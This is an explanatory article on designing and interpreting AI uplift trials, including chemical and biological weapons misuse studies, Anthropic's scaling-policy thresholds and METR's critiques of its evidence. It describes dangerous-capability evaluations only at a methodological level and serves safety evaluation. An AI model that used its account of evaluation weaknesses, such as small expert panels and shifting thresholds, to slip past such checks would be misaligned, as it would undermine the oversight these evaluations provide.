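Advice on avoiding problems in uplift studies is recent. In mid-2025, Paskov and colleagues interviewed 16 people who had run an uplift study or were running one. The studies they discussed ranged from under 20 participants to nearly 5,000, with a median of 110. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation*, from May 2026, adapts practices from fields such as medicine and economics into 33 guidelines. Researchers can use these as a checklist, but nobody has yet tested whether following them improves a study, so following them doesn't show that a study is good.

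### Start from the decision

The guidelines include a one-sentence template for stating a result. It has blanks for the people and task, the AI access, the effect size with its interval, the outcome, the alternative used for comparison and the period. Researchers can fill in everything except the effect size and interval before the study.

An employer might want a study to fill in the blank in this sentence: "Among our support staff, offering the assistant changed the number of issues resolved per hour by __, compared with our current help pages, over three months." A safety evaluator might need to know the effect on people with a year of laboratory training who have practiced with the model for a month and use it without safeguards. No single trial can answer both questions. If the people who commissioned the study can't agree on which question it should answer, recruiting more participants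 won't solve the problem.

They should also agree on what number would change the decision. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) sets such a number for an Amazon study of whether a model helps non-experts plan chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks. Experts rated the plans, and a gain counted only if it was statistically significant and covered at least a tenth of the rating scale. The minimum size keeps a trivial gain from counting just because the sample is large. But a fixed share of the scale works poorly for some outcomes. If the estimated chance of success rose from 1% to 9%, the gain would fall short of the threshold even though the chance had grown ninefold.

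### Participants

The people a decision is about are often expensive or impossible to recruit. One researcher interviewed by Paskov and colleagues used law students to study AI in legal work because practicing lawyers cost too much. Misuse studies use stand-ins because researchers can't recruit terrorists.

Researchers then have to say which features of the real group matter. Gupta and colleagues set a maximum level of training for each type of weapon, and a minimum for every type except nuclear. For biology, participants needed at least one relevant college course but could not have completed a degree in the field. The researchers invited more than 7,000 people to get 527 participants.

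An organization's own employees are easier to recruit than outsiders, but McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) warn in *STREAM (ChemBio)* that an AI company's staff may have more technical skill than the people of concern and may help each other. STREAM is a standard for reporting model results on chemistry and biology benchmarks. It does not cover uplift trials, but an appendix gives provisional advice on them, based on interviews with people who have run them.

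Researchers can use a varied sample to find out who benefits most, but according to the guidelines, testing whether an effect differs between groups takes about four times as many people as testing the average effect. Researchers who can't recruit that many should recruit the group the decision depends on and leave the others for later.

### A comparison group when search engines contain AI

Search engines now often answer a query with an AI-written summary, so participants given "only the internet" may use AI without trying to. Hong and colleagues blocked these summaries in their bench trial, along with all the chatbots they knew of. This allows a clean comparison between people with and without AI, but the people without it are using a version of the internet that few people still use. McCaslin and colleagues cite a similar approach at Anthropic, which compared AI with 2023-level online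 resources.

An employer deciding whether to buy a tool should usually leave search as it is, since staff without the tool would still have it. A safety evaluator has a reason to keep an older baseline as well. Suppose 10% of people complete a task with the internet alone, 15% with last year's model, 20% with this year's and 25% with next year's. If each study compares a model only with the one before, every study will find a gain of 5 points, and perhaps none will cause alarm, even though the completion rate has risen from 10% to 25%. One person interviewed by Paskov and colleagues called this a "boiling frog" problem.

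A trial with three groups can compare the new model with both no AI and the AI people already have. It needs about 50% more people than a trial with two groups of the same size.

### Freezing or updating the model

Hong and colleagues let participants use new models as they came out, the last of which arrived with only a few sessions left. Everyone in the LLM group got each model at the same time, so the comparison with the control group stayed fair. But the result is an average across different models. If an old model saves 10% of people's time in the first half of a trial and its replacement saves 30% in the second half, the average of 20% is inaccurate for both models.

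Testing one fixed version of the model gives a clear result and is the better choice for judging that version, but the version may be out of date by the time the study is published. An employer buying a subscription will get the updates anyway and may prefer a trial that includes them, provided the researchers report the effect separately for each period.

Unannounced updates are worse, because participants who start in March and those who start in June may be using different tools without anyone knowing. One interviewee noticed that a model had begun to refuse requests more often, though its name hadn't changed, and the researchers could no longer get the earlier version. Researchers can ask the developer to guarantee a fixed version for the length of the study. If the developer won't, they can send the model the same test questions every week and record when the answers change.

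### Training people whose skill is still rising

An interviewee at an AI company told Paskov and colleagues that complete beginners might show little uplift on a task but might succeed at it after six months of learning about AI. A trial that gives people a chatbot and no instruction measures what untrained users gain, which is the right figure for an employer who plans no training. But most of the practitioners McCaslin and colleagues interviewed thought that participants in tests of a model's maximum capability should have training or prior experience.

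If only the AI group gets training, it may also learn something about the subject, and the measured uplift will include the effect of that knowledge. Hong and colleagues avoided this by giving everyone the same four-hour course before assigning groups, using general examples unrelated to the trial's tasks. The course was still much shorter than the six months of experience a real user might have.

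Researchers can partly make up for a short study by testing AI skill at the start, assigning people to groups within each skill level, and reporting the effect by skill. Suppose beginners gain nothing and skilled users gain 20 points. If the share of skilled users rises from 30% to 70%, the average gain rises from 6 points to 14 with no change in the model. A reader who knows only the original average could not calculate the new one. Measuring uplift every week also helps. If uplift is still rising when the study ends, the study was too short to show the long-run effect.

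### Choosing outcomes

Under the guidelines, a study should have one main outcome, chosen in advance, and graders who do not know which group produced the work. Gupta and colleagues had two technical and two operational experts rate each plan, and added another expert when two scores differed widely.

If a later stage of the work matters to the decision, the study has to measure the outcome at that stage. *Echoes of AI* (2025) tested whether code written with AI is harder for other people to work on. Some developers added a feature to a program with AI, and others without it. The researchers then randomly assigned new developers, none of whom used AI, to extend one version or the other. A study that stopped at the first stage could record the time saved by the first developer and miss any extra work for the second.

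### How many people a doubling takes

For an outcome that people either achieve or don't, the number needed in each group is roughly

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the success rates without and with AI. The 7.85 corresponds to 80% power in a two-sided test at the 5% level. To detect a doubling of the completion rate in the bench trial's control group, from 6.6% to 13.2%, the formula gives about 318 people per group, and a slightly more exact version gives 320. That is 640 people in all, more than four times as many as took part.

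The number depends heavily on how many people succeed without AI:

| Success without AI | Success with AI | People per group |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 6% | 750 |
| 6.6% | 13.2% | 320 |
| 18.8% | 37.6% | 90 |
| 30% | 60% | 40 |

Hong and colleagues had planned for a success rate of 18.8%, based on expert advice and pilot tests, and they now recommend larger pilots. A pilot of 20 people would have been too small. If the true rate is 6.6%, there is about a one-in-four chance that none of the 20 succeed, and a fair chance that two or three do, which would suggest a rate of 10% or 15%.

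The guidelines recommend requiring a p-value below 0.005 for new claims about AI, on the grounds that false positives are especially harmful in a young field. This would raise the number of people needed per group from 320 to about 540. But a safety evaluator may be more worried about missing a real effect. In that case, it makes more sense to keep the usual 5% significance level and raise the power to 90%, which takes about 430 people per group.

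### What graded outcomes save and what they give up

A trial can need far fewer people if it counts the steps each person completes. In the invented four-step procedure from earlier, AI helped with the first three steps but not the last. A trial would need about 530 people per group to detect the rise in completion of the whole procedure, from about 3% to 7%, but only about 25 per group to detect the rise in the average number of steps completed.

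The smaller trial would provide almost no information about completion. It also depends on AI helping with the early steps, which most people reach. Suppose AI instead doubles the chance of passing the last step, from 10% to 20%, and has no effect on the others. The completion rate doubles, and a trial would need about 650 people per group to detect that. The average number of steps passed barely changes, so a trial measuring that would need about 23,000 per group.

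Researchers should score partial progress only if they have a reason to care about it, and should decide in advance how much each step is worth. For a difficult procedure, they could reasonably make progress the main outcome and still report completion with its full uncertainty interval, however wide.

### Whether to seek statistical power at all

Drawing on the Los Alamos pilot, Romero-Severson and colleagues argue that formal hypothesis tests make no sense for uplift studies in a real laboratory, because people vary too much in aptitude and motivation and the outcomes are too hard to measure. They would instead record in detail what people do with the AI, including the type and number of their mistakes, and give these observations as much weight as the success rates.

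They also recommend dividing the procedure into segments and letting every participant attempt each segment, even after failing the previous one. Everyone then provides evidence about every segment, but the study no longer measures how many people could complete the whole procedure unaided.

At Los Alamos, close observation revealed that the chatbot had referred to red buttons that didn't exist. In the larger bench trial, it revealed that bad advice was behind many of the failures. Developers can act on findings like these, but a risk ratio alone doesn't show them what to fix.

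The argument against statistical power is weak. Variation between people is the main reason to randomize and recruit many of them, since in a small group a few talented participants can create an apparent effect or hide a real one. Watching people use AI also cannot show how they would have done without it. Romero-Severson and colleagues say that regulators and developers do not currently use uplift studies to make go or no-go decisions, but Amazon's study, published a few months later, had thresholds for such decisions.

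Their own rule for sample size has a similar problem. They suggest that the number of people in the AI group should be about one divided by the chance that a determined person gives up after a failure, so a 1% chance would require about 100 people. They reason that a study should be able to detect a success that happens about 1% of the time. But with 100 people, the chance of seeing at least one such success is only 63%, and a single success would not show that AI had caused it.

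A team that can recruit only ten people should follow the Los Alamos advice, because ten people can reveal a lot about mistakes but are too few to estimate success rates with any precision. Measuring the size of the uplift requires both the observations and enough statistical power.

### Randomizing tasks, people, teams or dates

| What researchers randomize | Main advantage | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
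| Tasks | Each person serves as their own comparison | People withhold tasks or carry lessons from one to the next |
| People | The study can follow learning over time | Colleagues share the tool or its output |
| Teams | The study captures changes in how people work together | It needs many more people |
| Rollout dates | Everyone gets the tool in the end | The comparison ends when the last group gets it |

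In METR's first trial of programmers, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, a simulated coin flip decided whether a developer could use AI on each task. Comparing people with themselves removes most differences in ability. If a person's scores on two tasks have a correlation of 0.6, about 40 people who do one task each way can detect a standardized mean difference of 0.4. Detecting the same difference would take about 200 people split into two groups. But the method works only if people submit their tasks regardless of how the coin might land, and METR is changing its design because many developers stopped doing so.

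*Code with Me or for Me?* (2025) used the same idea to compare two AI tools. Each participant spent 40 minutes with a coding assistant and 40 with an agent, in random order, so nobody had to work without AI. This design suits short tasks with a fixed answer. It can't measure lasting learning, because participants carry what they learned with the first tool into the second session.

The order of conditions can make results misleading even in a large study. In Gupta and colleagues' design, one group planned without the model on the first day and revised its plans with the model on the second. A control group planned without the model and did not come back, so any improvement on the second day includes the benefit of having another day. Inviting the control group back to revise without the model would have separated that benefit from the model's. The comparison between people who started with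 the model and people who started without it avoids this problem.

Randomizing teams makes sense if colleagues share work or if the benefit depends on everyone having the tool. Members of a team tend to resemble each other, so each person adds less information. With teams of ten and a fairly low intraclass correlation (a measure of that resemblance) of 0.1, the trial needs 1.9 times as many people, or about 610 per group instead of 320.

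Companies often introduce tools in phases anyway, and one of Paskov and colleagues' interviewees considers this a cheap and neglected opportunity for research. If a random draw decides which offices go first, researchers can compare them with the offices still waiting. If managers decide, the offices keenest to use the tool will probably go first, which would bias the comparison. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* notes that natural experiments like these are more realistic but often lack data on individual tasks, so they may show that output rose but not why.

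### Registration and compliance

Registering the main outcome and analysis in advance makes it harder to pick a flattering result later, but the plan can still change. On the second day of their trial, Hong and colleagues found that the pass mark for the first exercise was holding too many people back, so they added an easier one for moving on. After the trial, they also lowered the threshold for producing the virus, because the materials they had supplied made the original one unrealistic. They did this before learning which group each result came from and reported both changes, so readers have little reason to suspect them of favoring one side.

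The registration should also state how the study will handle people who break the rules, since a control group can get AI far more easily than patients in a drug trial can get an experimental drug. If 20% of the control group use AI and 20% of the AI group don't, the measured gap shrinks to 60% of its full size, and the trial needs almost three times as many people to detect it.

Hong and colleagues issued laptops and phones that blocked AI, kept the groups in separate rooms and asked about AI use at the end. Four of the 76 people in the control group admitted to using AI occasionally. Other practitioners offer an "amnesty" after the study, when people can admit to breaking the rules without losing pay. Bonuses for success make participants' motivation more realistic but give the control group a reason to cheat.

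Some of the practitioners would remove rule-breakers from the data. That is risky as a main analysis, because the control participants who break the rules may be the ones who were struggling. Removing them would leave an unusually able control group and make the AI look less useful than it is. The guidelines sensibly use the intent-to-treat effect, which counts everyone in their assigned group, as the main result.

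### What to report

One interviewee complained that AI developers, in the reports they publish with new models, often don't say whether participants had a day or a week, or whether the task was a multiple-choice exam or an intensive planning exercise. STREAM's provisional advice would fix much of this by having researchers describe how they chose the task and recruited people, what the sample was large enough to show, which models and safeguards were in place, what training people had and how they dealt with cheating. If a detail would help someone cause harm, McCaslin and colleagues suggest giving it to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, which can then publish a statement about it.

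Studies also need to be published. Interviewees did not expect three of the 16 studies they discussed to be published, for commercial or security reasons. A public register would at least show that unpublished studies exist.

### Measuring the fall directly

None of these choices shows how much an effect shrinks between a controlled study and ordinary work. To measure that, researchers could test the same people with the same tool in both settings.

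Suppose 600 employees write reports as part of their job. In the first week, each writes two reports on set topics, one with AI and one without, in random order. Each then does the same with two reports from their own workload. For the next three months, a random half have the tool for their everyday work. Managers list the reports in advance so that the tool does not change which ones people write, and the researchers measure time and quality in the same way throughout. The results might look like this:

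| Invented condition | Time saved |
|---|---|
| Set topics, using the tool | 30% |
| Reports from people's own workload, using the tool | 22% |
| Everyday work, with the tool on offer | 12% |

The first 8 points of the fall come from the change of task. If records show that people used the tool on 70% of their everyday reports, the lack of use on the others would explain a further drop from 22% to about 15%, assuming the reports done without it were no different from the rest. The last 3 points could come from careless use, interruptions or control-group members who found the tool elsewhere. Publication bias doesn't contribute to the fall if the researchers commit to publishing every stage.

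The first week could change the result, because it teaches everyone to use the tool and may tempt the control group to keep using it. Randomly excusing a third of the employees from that week would show how much it affects the result.

Measuring how much an effect shrinks also takes more people than measuring the effect itself. If the 22% and the 12% each have a standard error of 3 points and the errors are independent, the 95% interval around the 10-point fall runs from about 2 to 18 points, so a firm could tell that the effect shrinks but not by how much.

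### Cost and timing

In a February 2026 post for METR, one of the bench trial's senior authors wrote that the trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year, and that AI companies launched four frontier models while it was running. Developers usually have only days or weeks between finishing a model and releasing it, so they can't run a trial like this for each one.

The post argues that money is less of an obstacle than finding people who can run such a trial well. It puts the estimated cost of two leading biology benchmarks at $0.4 million and $2.9 million, and the trial's cost at about $12,400 per participant. At that rate, a trial with the 640 people needed to detect a doubling would cost about $8 million, though the actual cost would be lower because most of the costs are fixed. Giving participants access to another model is cheap, but measuring that model's own effect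 would require another group of people.

The post proposes running trials about twice a year to check the benchmarks that developers would run on every model in between. Romero-Severson and colleagues similarly suggest using a large trial to find where AI helps people, then building a benchmark from those points. Either plan would be much better than relying on benchmarks that nobody has compared with human performance. But two trials a year would provide only about four comparisons in two years, and the post notes that models tend to surpass experts on a new benchmark within months. A link between benchmark scores and uplift in one generation of models might not hold for the next.

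The plan also assumes that a developer can tighten a model's safeguards if a later trial finds a problem. That is possible for a model the developer hosts, but not for one whose weights anyone can download. For periods when decision-makers need constant evidence, the post suggests a continuous trial that keeps recruiting participants and tests them with new models as they appear.

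## Turning a result into a forecast or a safety decision

Few people who need an uplift figure can run their own trial. They usually have one or two studies of other people using an older model, and must forecast the effect in their own case. The best forecast combines these studies with what similar tools have achieved. Whether to act on it depends on how much harm each kind of mistake would do. A company buying a tool and an evaluator judging whether a model is dangerous can therefore reasonably draw opposite conclusions from the same number.

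### Combining a study with earlier evidence

Suppose that, before seeing a study, a reader expects a new tool to raise performance by an SMD of 0.10, with a standard deviation of 0.15. Statisticians call this expectation a prior. If it follows a bell curve, the reader expects about two thirds of such tools to have effects between −0.05 and 0.25. The study then finds an effect of 0.60 with a standard error of 0.30.

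As before, each figure is weighted by one over its variance, so the prior has a weight of 1/0.15², or about 44, and the study has a weight of 1/0.30², or about 11. The study therefore has 20% of the total weight, and the combined estimate is 0.8 × 0.10 + 0.2 × 0.60 = 0.20. Its standard deviation is 0.13, so the true effect is probably between −0.06 and 0.46.

A larger study with the same result would deserve much more weight:

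| People per group | Standard error | Weight on the study | Combined estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 | 0.30 | 20% | 0.20 |
| 89 | 0.15 | 50% | 0.35 |
| 200 | 0.10 | 69% | 0.45 |
| 800 | 0.05 | 90% | 0.55 |

This is why no fixed discount suits every study. The same headline figure of 0.60 shrinks by two thirds in the first row and by less than a tenth in the last.

The formula corrects for chance and, if the prior describes all the tools researchers test rather than just those with published successes, for journals' preference for significant results. It does not correct for flaws in the study itself, so if the researchers reported only the best of five outcomes or gave the control group unusually little help, the reader should lower the 0.60 estimate or increase its standard error before combining it with the prior.

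The shape of the prior matters too. Suppose nine tools in ten have an effect of 0.05 and one in ten has an effect of 0.55. The average is still 0.10 and the standard deviation is still 0.15. After the small study, the best guess is 0.24, but no tool has that effect. The tool has a 37% chance of being one of the strong ones and a 63% chance of having an effect of only 0.05. A buyer in this position would learn a lot from a second trial.

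### Choosing the prior

Education is the obvious source for a prior because its funders have published large trials whether or not the programs worked. The average effect in those trials was 0.06, so a prior of 0.10 is slightly high. The trials mostly measured learning rather than performance with a tool, so they are a fair guide to a new AI tutor but a poor one to a coding assistant.

Research on AI and learning gives a very different prior. The adjusted average was 0.196, and the prediction interval implied a standard deviation of nearly 0.9. With that prior, the small study's 0.60 shrinks only to about 0.56. Most of the change comes from the larger standard deviation. Raising the prior's average from 0.10 to 0.196 while keeping the standard deviation at 0.15 would move the combined estimate only from 0.20 to 0.28. Flawed studies probably account for some of the 0.9, so the right estimate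 is likely between 0.28 and 0.56, a range too wide to be very useful.

A reader can check whether the choice of prior affects the decision by trying two or three defensible ones. If the decision changes, the study is too small to settle the question, and it is better to admit that than to pick the prior that gives the preferred answer. For a workplace tool, the best prior comes from trials of similar tools that measured the same outcome. For novices doing laboratory work with AI, only one sizable trial is available.

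### The same estimate, two decisions

A company that buys a tool for all its staff gets the average gain. Suppose the tool has to raise performance by 0.30 to be worth its price. The study alone suggests buying it, but the combined estimate of 0.20 is too low. There is still a 23% chance that the true effect is above 0.30, so a cheap pilot might be worthwhile. If the company decides wrongly, it loses some license fees or waits a year for a useful tool.

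Suppose a safety evaluator has the same estimate for a dangerous skill and considers anything above 0.30 unacceptable. If missing a danger would be ten times as bad as adding unnecessary safeguards, the evaluator should add safeguards whenever the chance of danger exceeds one in eleven, or 9%. The chance here is 23%, so the evaluator should add them, even though the company decided not to buy on the same evidence.

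The true cost ratio could be much higher than ten. Anthropic says in its August 2026 risk report, as quoted by the blogger thezvi in *Anthropic Risk Report*, that a 1% annual chance of an event as damaging as COVID-19 could imply expected damages of hundreds of billions of dollars. By that estimate, raising the annual chance by a hundredth of a percentage point would add billions of dollars a year in expected damages. But safeguards also block legitimate researchers, so an evaluator cannot simply assume the worst about every model.

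The evaluator also needs a different estimate than the company does. If 1,000 people might attempt something dangerous and AI lets ten of the most persistent succeed who would otherwise have failed, the average success rate rises by one percentage point. A company would ignore a gain that small, and a trial of ordinary volunteers would almost certainly fail to detect it.

Forecasting the uplift from a future model requires a guess about how its effect will compare with that of the models already tested. Even applying the old estimate unchanged assumes that the new model is no better. The bench trial of biology novices gave a pooled risk ratio of 1.42 for mid-2025 models, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. Suppose an evaluator guesses that a newer model multiplies that ratio by 1.35, an invented figure with a plausible range of 0.6 to 3. The forecast for the newer model is then about 1.9,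 with a range from 0.7 to 5.2.

### When a null result is reassuring

The bench trial's null result would be evidence of safety only if the upper end of its interval were below the level that would cause concern. The interval reaches 2.62, so the result gives little reassurance to an evaluator who worries about a doubling.

Ruling out a doubling of the success rate takes more people than detecting one. If 6.6% of people succeed with or without AI, a trial needs about 460 people per group to have an 80% chance of putting the upper confidence limit on the ratio of success rates below 2. Detecting a real doubling from 6.6% with the same probability takes about 320 per group. Even if the larger trial ruled out a doubling, the result would apply only to the people, model and period it covered.

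*Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (Brent and McKelvey, 2025) warns that flawed safety assessments may create a false sense of security, particularly if they assume that attackers lack hands-on skill. The paper discusses a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to build an explosive. One case can't show how common such people are or how much AI would add to their abilities.

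### How forecasters reacted to the bench trial

Before anyone knew the bench trial's results, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate forecasts), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict them. Their median forecasts for the core tasks' completion rate were 12% with the internet alone and 27% with LLMs as well. The actual rates were 6.6% and 5.2%.

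Superforecasters came closest, with median forecasts of 8% success without LLMs and 16% with them. Virologists were furthest off, at 30% and 40%. But the virologists expected LLMs to raise success by only about a third, while the superforecasters expected it to double. The virologists' main mistake was therefore overestimating how well novices would do without LLMs, perhaps because experts forget how hard the work is for a beginner. The groups were small, and none of the differences between them was statistically significant.

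The institute also asked how likely people were to cause an outbreak in 2028, by accident or on purpose, that killed at least 100,000 people or did $1 trillion in damage. The median answer was 0.3%. The middle half of the answers ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range.

Three months later, 65 of the forecasters answered again, knowing the trial's results and one another's predictions. Twenty-six lowered their estimate of the risk, 30 did not change it and nine raised it. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Among the 15 who had predicted the trial most accurately, it fell from 0.18% to 0.10%.

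A modest change in the forecast was reasonable because the trial was too small to rule out a doubling, and it tested 2025 models when the question was about 2028. The forecasters also had to consider many things the trial did not measure, such as how many people would want to cause an outbreak.

Finally, the institute asked them to imagine that someone repeated the trial with 2026 models:

| Imagined result of a repeat | Median chance of a large outbreak |
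|---|---|
| 5% succeed with LLMs | 0.3% |
| 25% succeed with LLMs, 5% without | 0.7% |
| 50% succeed with LLMs | 1.3% |

A fivefold uplift in laboratory skill thus corresponded to only about a twofold increase in risk. Skill is one of several obstacles an attacker faces, and the question also covered laboratory accidents, which better chatbots for novices would not make much more common. If accidents made up half of the original 0.3%, the risk of a deliberate outbreak would have nearly quadrupled, from 0.15% to 0.55%.

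The forecasters did not expect such a result soon. They predicted that 7% of the LLM group would succeed in a 2026 repeat and 11% in 2030. Half of the 2026 forecasts fell between 6% and 7.5%, which shows how closely the forecasters agreed. A trial's result is harder to predict, because even if the true success rate were exactly 7%, chance alone could produce anything from about 3% to 13% in a group of 77. The institute also notes that models have tended to improve on benchmarks faster than most forecasters expected.

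### How Anthropic uses uplift trials

Anthropic uses uplift trials in its Responsible Scaling Policy, its voluntary rules for managing catastrophic risks from its models. The policy has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses the first, CB-1, if it can significantly help people with basic technical training make known weapons. The second, CB-2, concerns new weapons that could do far more damage. Anthropic already treats its recent top models as having CB-1 capabilities, so the harder question is whether they have reached CB-2.

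Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) reports a trial related to known weapons. Biologists with PhDs but no weapons expertise had 16 hours to write a plan for a difficult, published laboratory procedure. Graders checked each plan for 18 critical failures, any one of which would have ruined the procedure. Anthropic decided in advance to consider the result notable if the group using the model averaged fewer than 1.8 failures.

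| Who wrote the plans | Number | Average critical failures |
|---|---|---|
| Biologists with Opus 4.5 (earlier trial) | 10 | 5.6 |
| Biologists with Opus 4.6 | 10 | 6.6 |
| Biologists with Mythos Preview | 12 | 4.3 |
| Mythos Preview working alone | 5 runs | 4.0 |

Six more biologists had only the internet and did significantly worse than the group with Mythos Preview. The model therefore gave uplift, but the plans still fell well short of the preset level.

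The groups are too small to support finer comparisons. People appeared to do worse with Opus 4.6 than with the older Opus 4.5, but chance could easily produce a gap of one failure between groups of ten if individual scores had a standard deviation of two failures. The Opus 4.5 group could also spread its 16 hours over four days instead of three.

The preset level applies to the average quality of the plans, not to how much the model improved them, so a group of very able biologists could reach it without any help. One flawless plan would barely change the average, but it might be all an attacker needs. The best plan in this trial had two critical failures.

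A second trial in the same card used a rule better suited to that concern. Ten biologists used Mythos Preview to plan a catastrophe, and Anthropic would have considered even one plan notable if graders judged it credible and substantially improved by the model, and if the results stood out from those with earlier models. No plan met the standard. But zero successes among ten people is compatible with a true success rate as high as 26%, which is weak reassurance about a rare but disastrous outcome.

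### Small panels and harder judgments

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two versions of one model, followed in June and again reported trials with small groups. Five teams of three worked on the catastrophe-planning task, and none produced a plan free of critical gaps. In a chemistry trial, seven chemists used the model and three had only the internet.

The strongest sign of CB-2 capability came from a beneficial planning exercise in biology. Six teams, each pairing a biologist with an LLM expert, used Mythos 5. Three of the biologists were specialists in the subject and three were not, yet two of the three non-specialist teams beat all the specialist teams. Anthropic took this as a sign that the model could make up for missing expertise. But if all six teams had been equally good, non-specialists would still have taken the top two places by chance one time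 in five. Graders also estimated that the 16 hours of work would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI, though no team worked without AI to test that estimate.

Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 was near the border of CB-2 but had not crossed it, and said this judgment was much less clear than for earlier models. One reason was that AI tends to do worse in real use than on well-defined tests, so Anthropic gave less weight to impressive results from short trials. This is the same kind of discount as in the formula above, but Anthropic didn't state its size. Anthropic also argued that getting the most from a model still takes both scientific and LLM expertise. That is less reassuring for CB-2, which concerns well-resourced teams, because they could recruit people with both.

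Anthropic still restricted the model's release despite the verdict. Fable 5, the public version, routes some biology requests to a weaker model, and only vetted users can get the full capabilities. These restrictions are sensible when the probability is below one half but far from zero.

In later cards, Anthropic similarly treats both Claude Opus 5 (from July) and Mythos 5.1 as having CB-1 but not CB-2 capabilities.

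Outside reviewers agree that Mythos 5.1 probably falls short of CB-2, but they object that the verdict depends on so few experts. The human evaluations may have involved fewer than ten, with just three assessing chemical weapons. If one expert in ten would have given a model an alarming rating, a panel of three would include no such expert 73% of the time. The reviewers also estimate that in one automated test, the people who set the human benchmark had two to ten times the model's resources, which could make the model look less capable than it is. They want Anthropic to use more experts and let outsiders check its conclusions about chemical and biological risk.

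### A threshold that changed

Anthropic changed the definition of its CB-2 threshold while its models were approaching it. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the threshold used to cover AI that could "significantly help" threat actors and now covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. The August risk report says Anthropic's models may provide significant uplift to threat actors but do not meet the new threshold.

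Anthropic had already said in the April card that on a very literal reading, many models gave "significant help" just by making people more productive, and that it would probably revise the wording. The revision took effect on May 26, two weeks before the June card. Anthropic said then that the revision would make the threshold "better track the threat model of concern".

There is a good case for the new wording, because a threshold that a search engine might cross doesn't help anyone decide when to add safeguards. But it could miss a real danger, since a model might triple an expert team's chance of success without replacing any of its members. The blogger thezvi considers substitution a reasonable main scenario but worries about looking only at that one. In the same post, thezvi argues that developers should face a much higher bar for loosening their rules, especially when a model is about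 to trigger them.

The revision also makes Anthropic's verdicts hard to compare over time, because it changed what trial researchers call the target effect. A model that stays below CB-2 in August has passed a different test from one that stayed below it in February.

### Does AI speed up AI research?

Anthropic's policy has another threshold for AI that greatly accelerates AI development. One way AI can cross it is by doubling the pace of progress. In April, Anthropic clarified that "progress" means improvement in what AI systems can do, not in the productivity of the people building them.

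In a survey for the Mythos Preview card, Anthropic's technical staff reported that the model made them, on average, about four times as productive as they would be without AI. Anthropic still estimated that overall progress was less than twice as fast, partly because promising ideas need large experiments and computing power is limited. It estimated that doubling the pace of progress through higher productivity would require a productivity gain roughly ten times as large.

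If progress rises as a fixed power of productivity, those figures imply that a fourfold productivity gain makes progress only about 1.3 times as fast. But if progress rose with the square root of productivity, a fourfold gain would double it, and Anthropic would have crossed its threshold. The conclusion depends on how strongly progress responds to productivity, which is very hard to measure.

The fourfold figure may be too high, given how badly the programmers in METR's first trial misjudged their own speed. Anthropic also found overestimation when it looked into early claims that the model had independently made major research contributions. The contributions were real, but they were smaller than they had first seemed, or humans had supplied more of the ideas.

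METR reviewed an earlier staff survey that Anthropic had used in its February 2026 risk report to argue that the risk from automated research was very low. METR criticized the survey's small sample, coarse answers and question framing, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". It also pointed out that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research well before it could replace every researcher. METR said it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had seen only Anthropic's evidence, but it agreed because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model.

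METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, updated to cover Anthropic's planned corrections, still finds that the report does not adequately support its conclusion. In the April survey, one of 18 staff thought Mythos Preview could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer. With a sample that small, a few different answers would give a quite different impression.

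Records of completed work avoid the problem of self-estimates, but they don't directly measure how much faster people work overall. In June 2026, according to Tom's Hardware, Anthropic said that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into its codebase. If researchers had spent 30% of their time writing code and AI now did all of it instantly, their work overall would go only about 1.4 times as fast.

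Anthropic also tests whether models can find the cause of problems that its staff have already solved. According to thezvi's account of the August risk report, Mythos Preview diagnosed 54.8% of them, Mythos 5 diagnosed 50.3%, and an unreleased model called Model 2 diagnosed 62.8%. Anthropic thinks a model that could fully replace its research staff would score about 85%. The test leaves out problems that Mythos Preview solves reliably, so models would score higher on an ordinary mix of problems. But finding the cause of a known problem is only part of research, and a model that can't replace any researchers could still make all of them faster.

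Direct measures of progress do not settle the question either. In the April card, Anthropic compared how fast its models improved before and after several dates and found that the pace had risen by a factor of 1.86 to 4.3, depending on the date. It attributed the rise to human research, mainly because the people involved said in interviews that AI had not helped much. That explanation is plausible because the models they had at the time were weaker, but outsiders cannot check it.

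By August, Anthropic said that AI was making its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast. METR later found that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. This does not necessarily contradict Anthropic's statement, because a company's overall pace also depends on its staff and computing power, while the threshold includes only the speedup due to AI.

The evidence is becoming more subjective as the decision gets closer. *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (Axios, 2026) quotes Anthropic as saying that it is less confident in its assessment of Model 2 than in earlier ones because its most concrete tests "no longer capture increases in models' capabilities". A randomized trial comparing research teams using older models with teams using newer ones would be better evidence than another staff survey. Without such a trial,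 a fourfold productivity estimate is a poor forecast of how fast AI will improve, but it is enough reason to prepare safeguards before the pace of improvement has clearly doubled.
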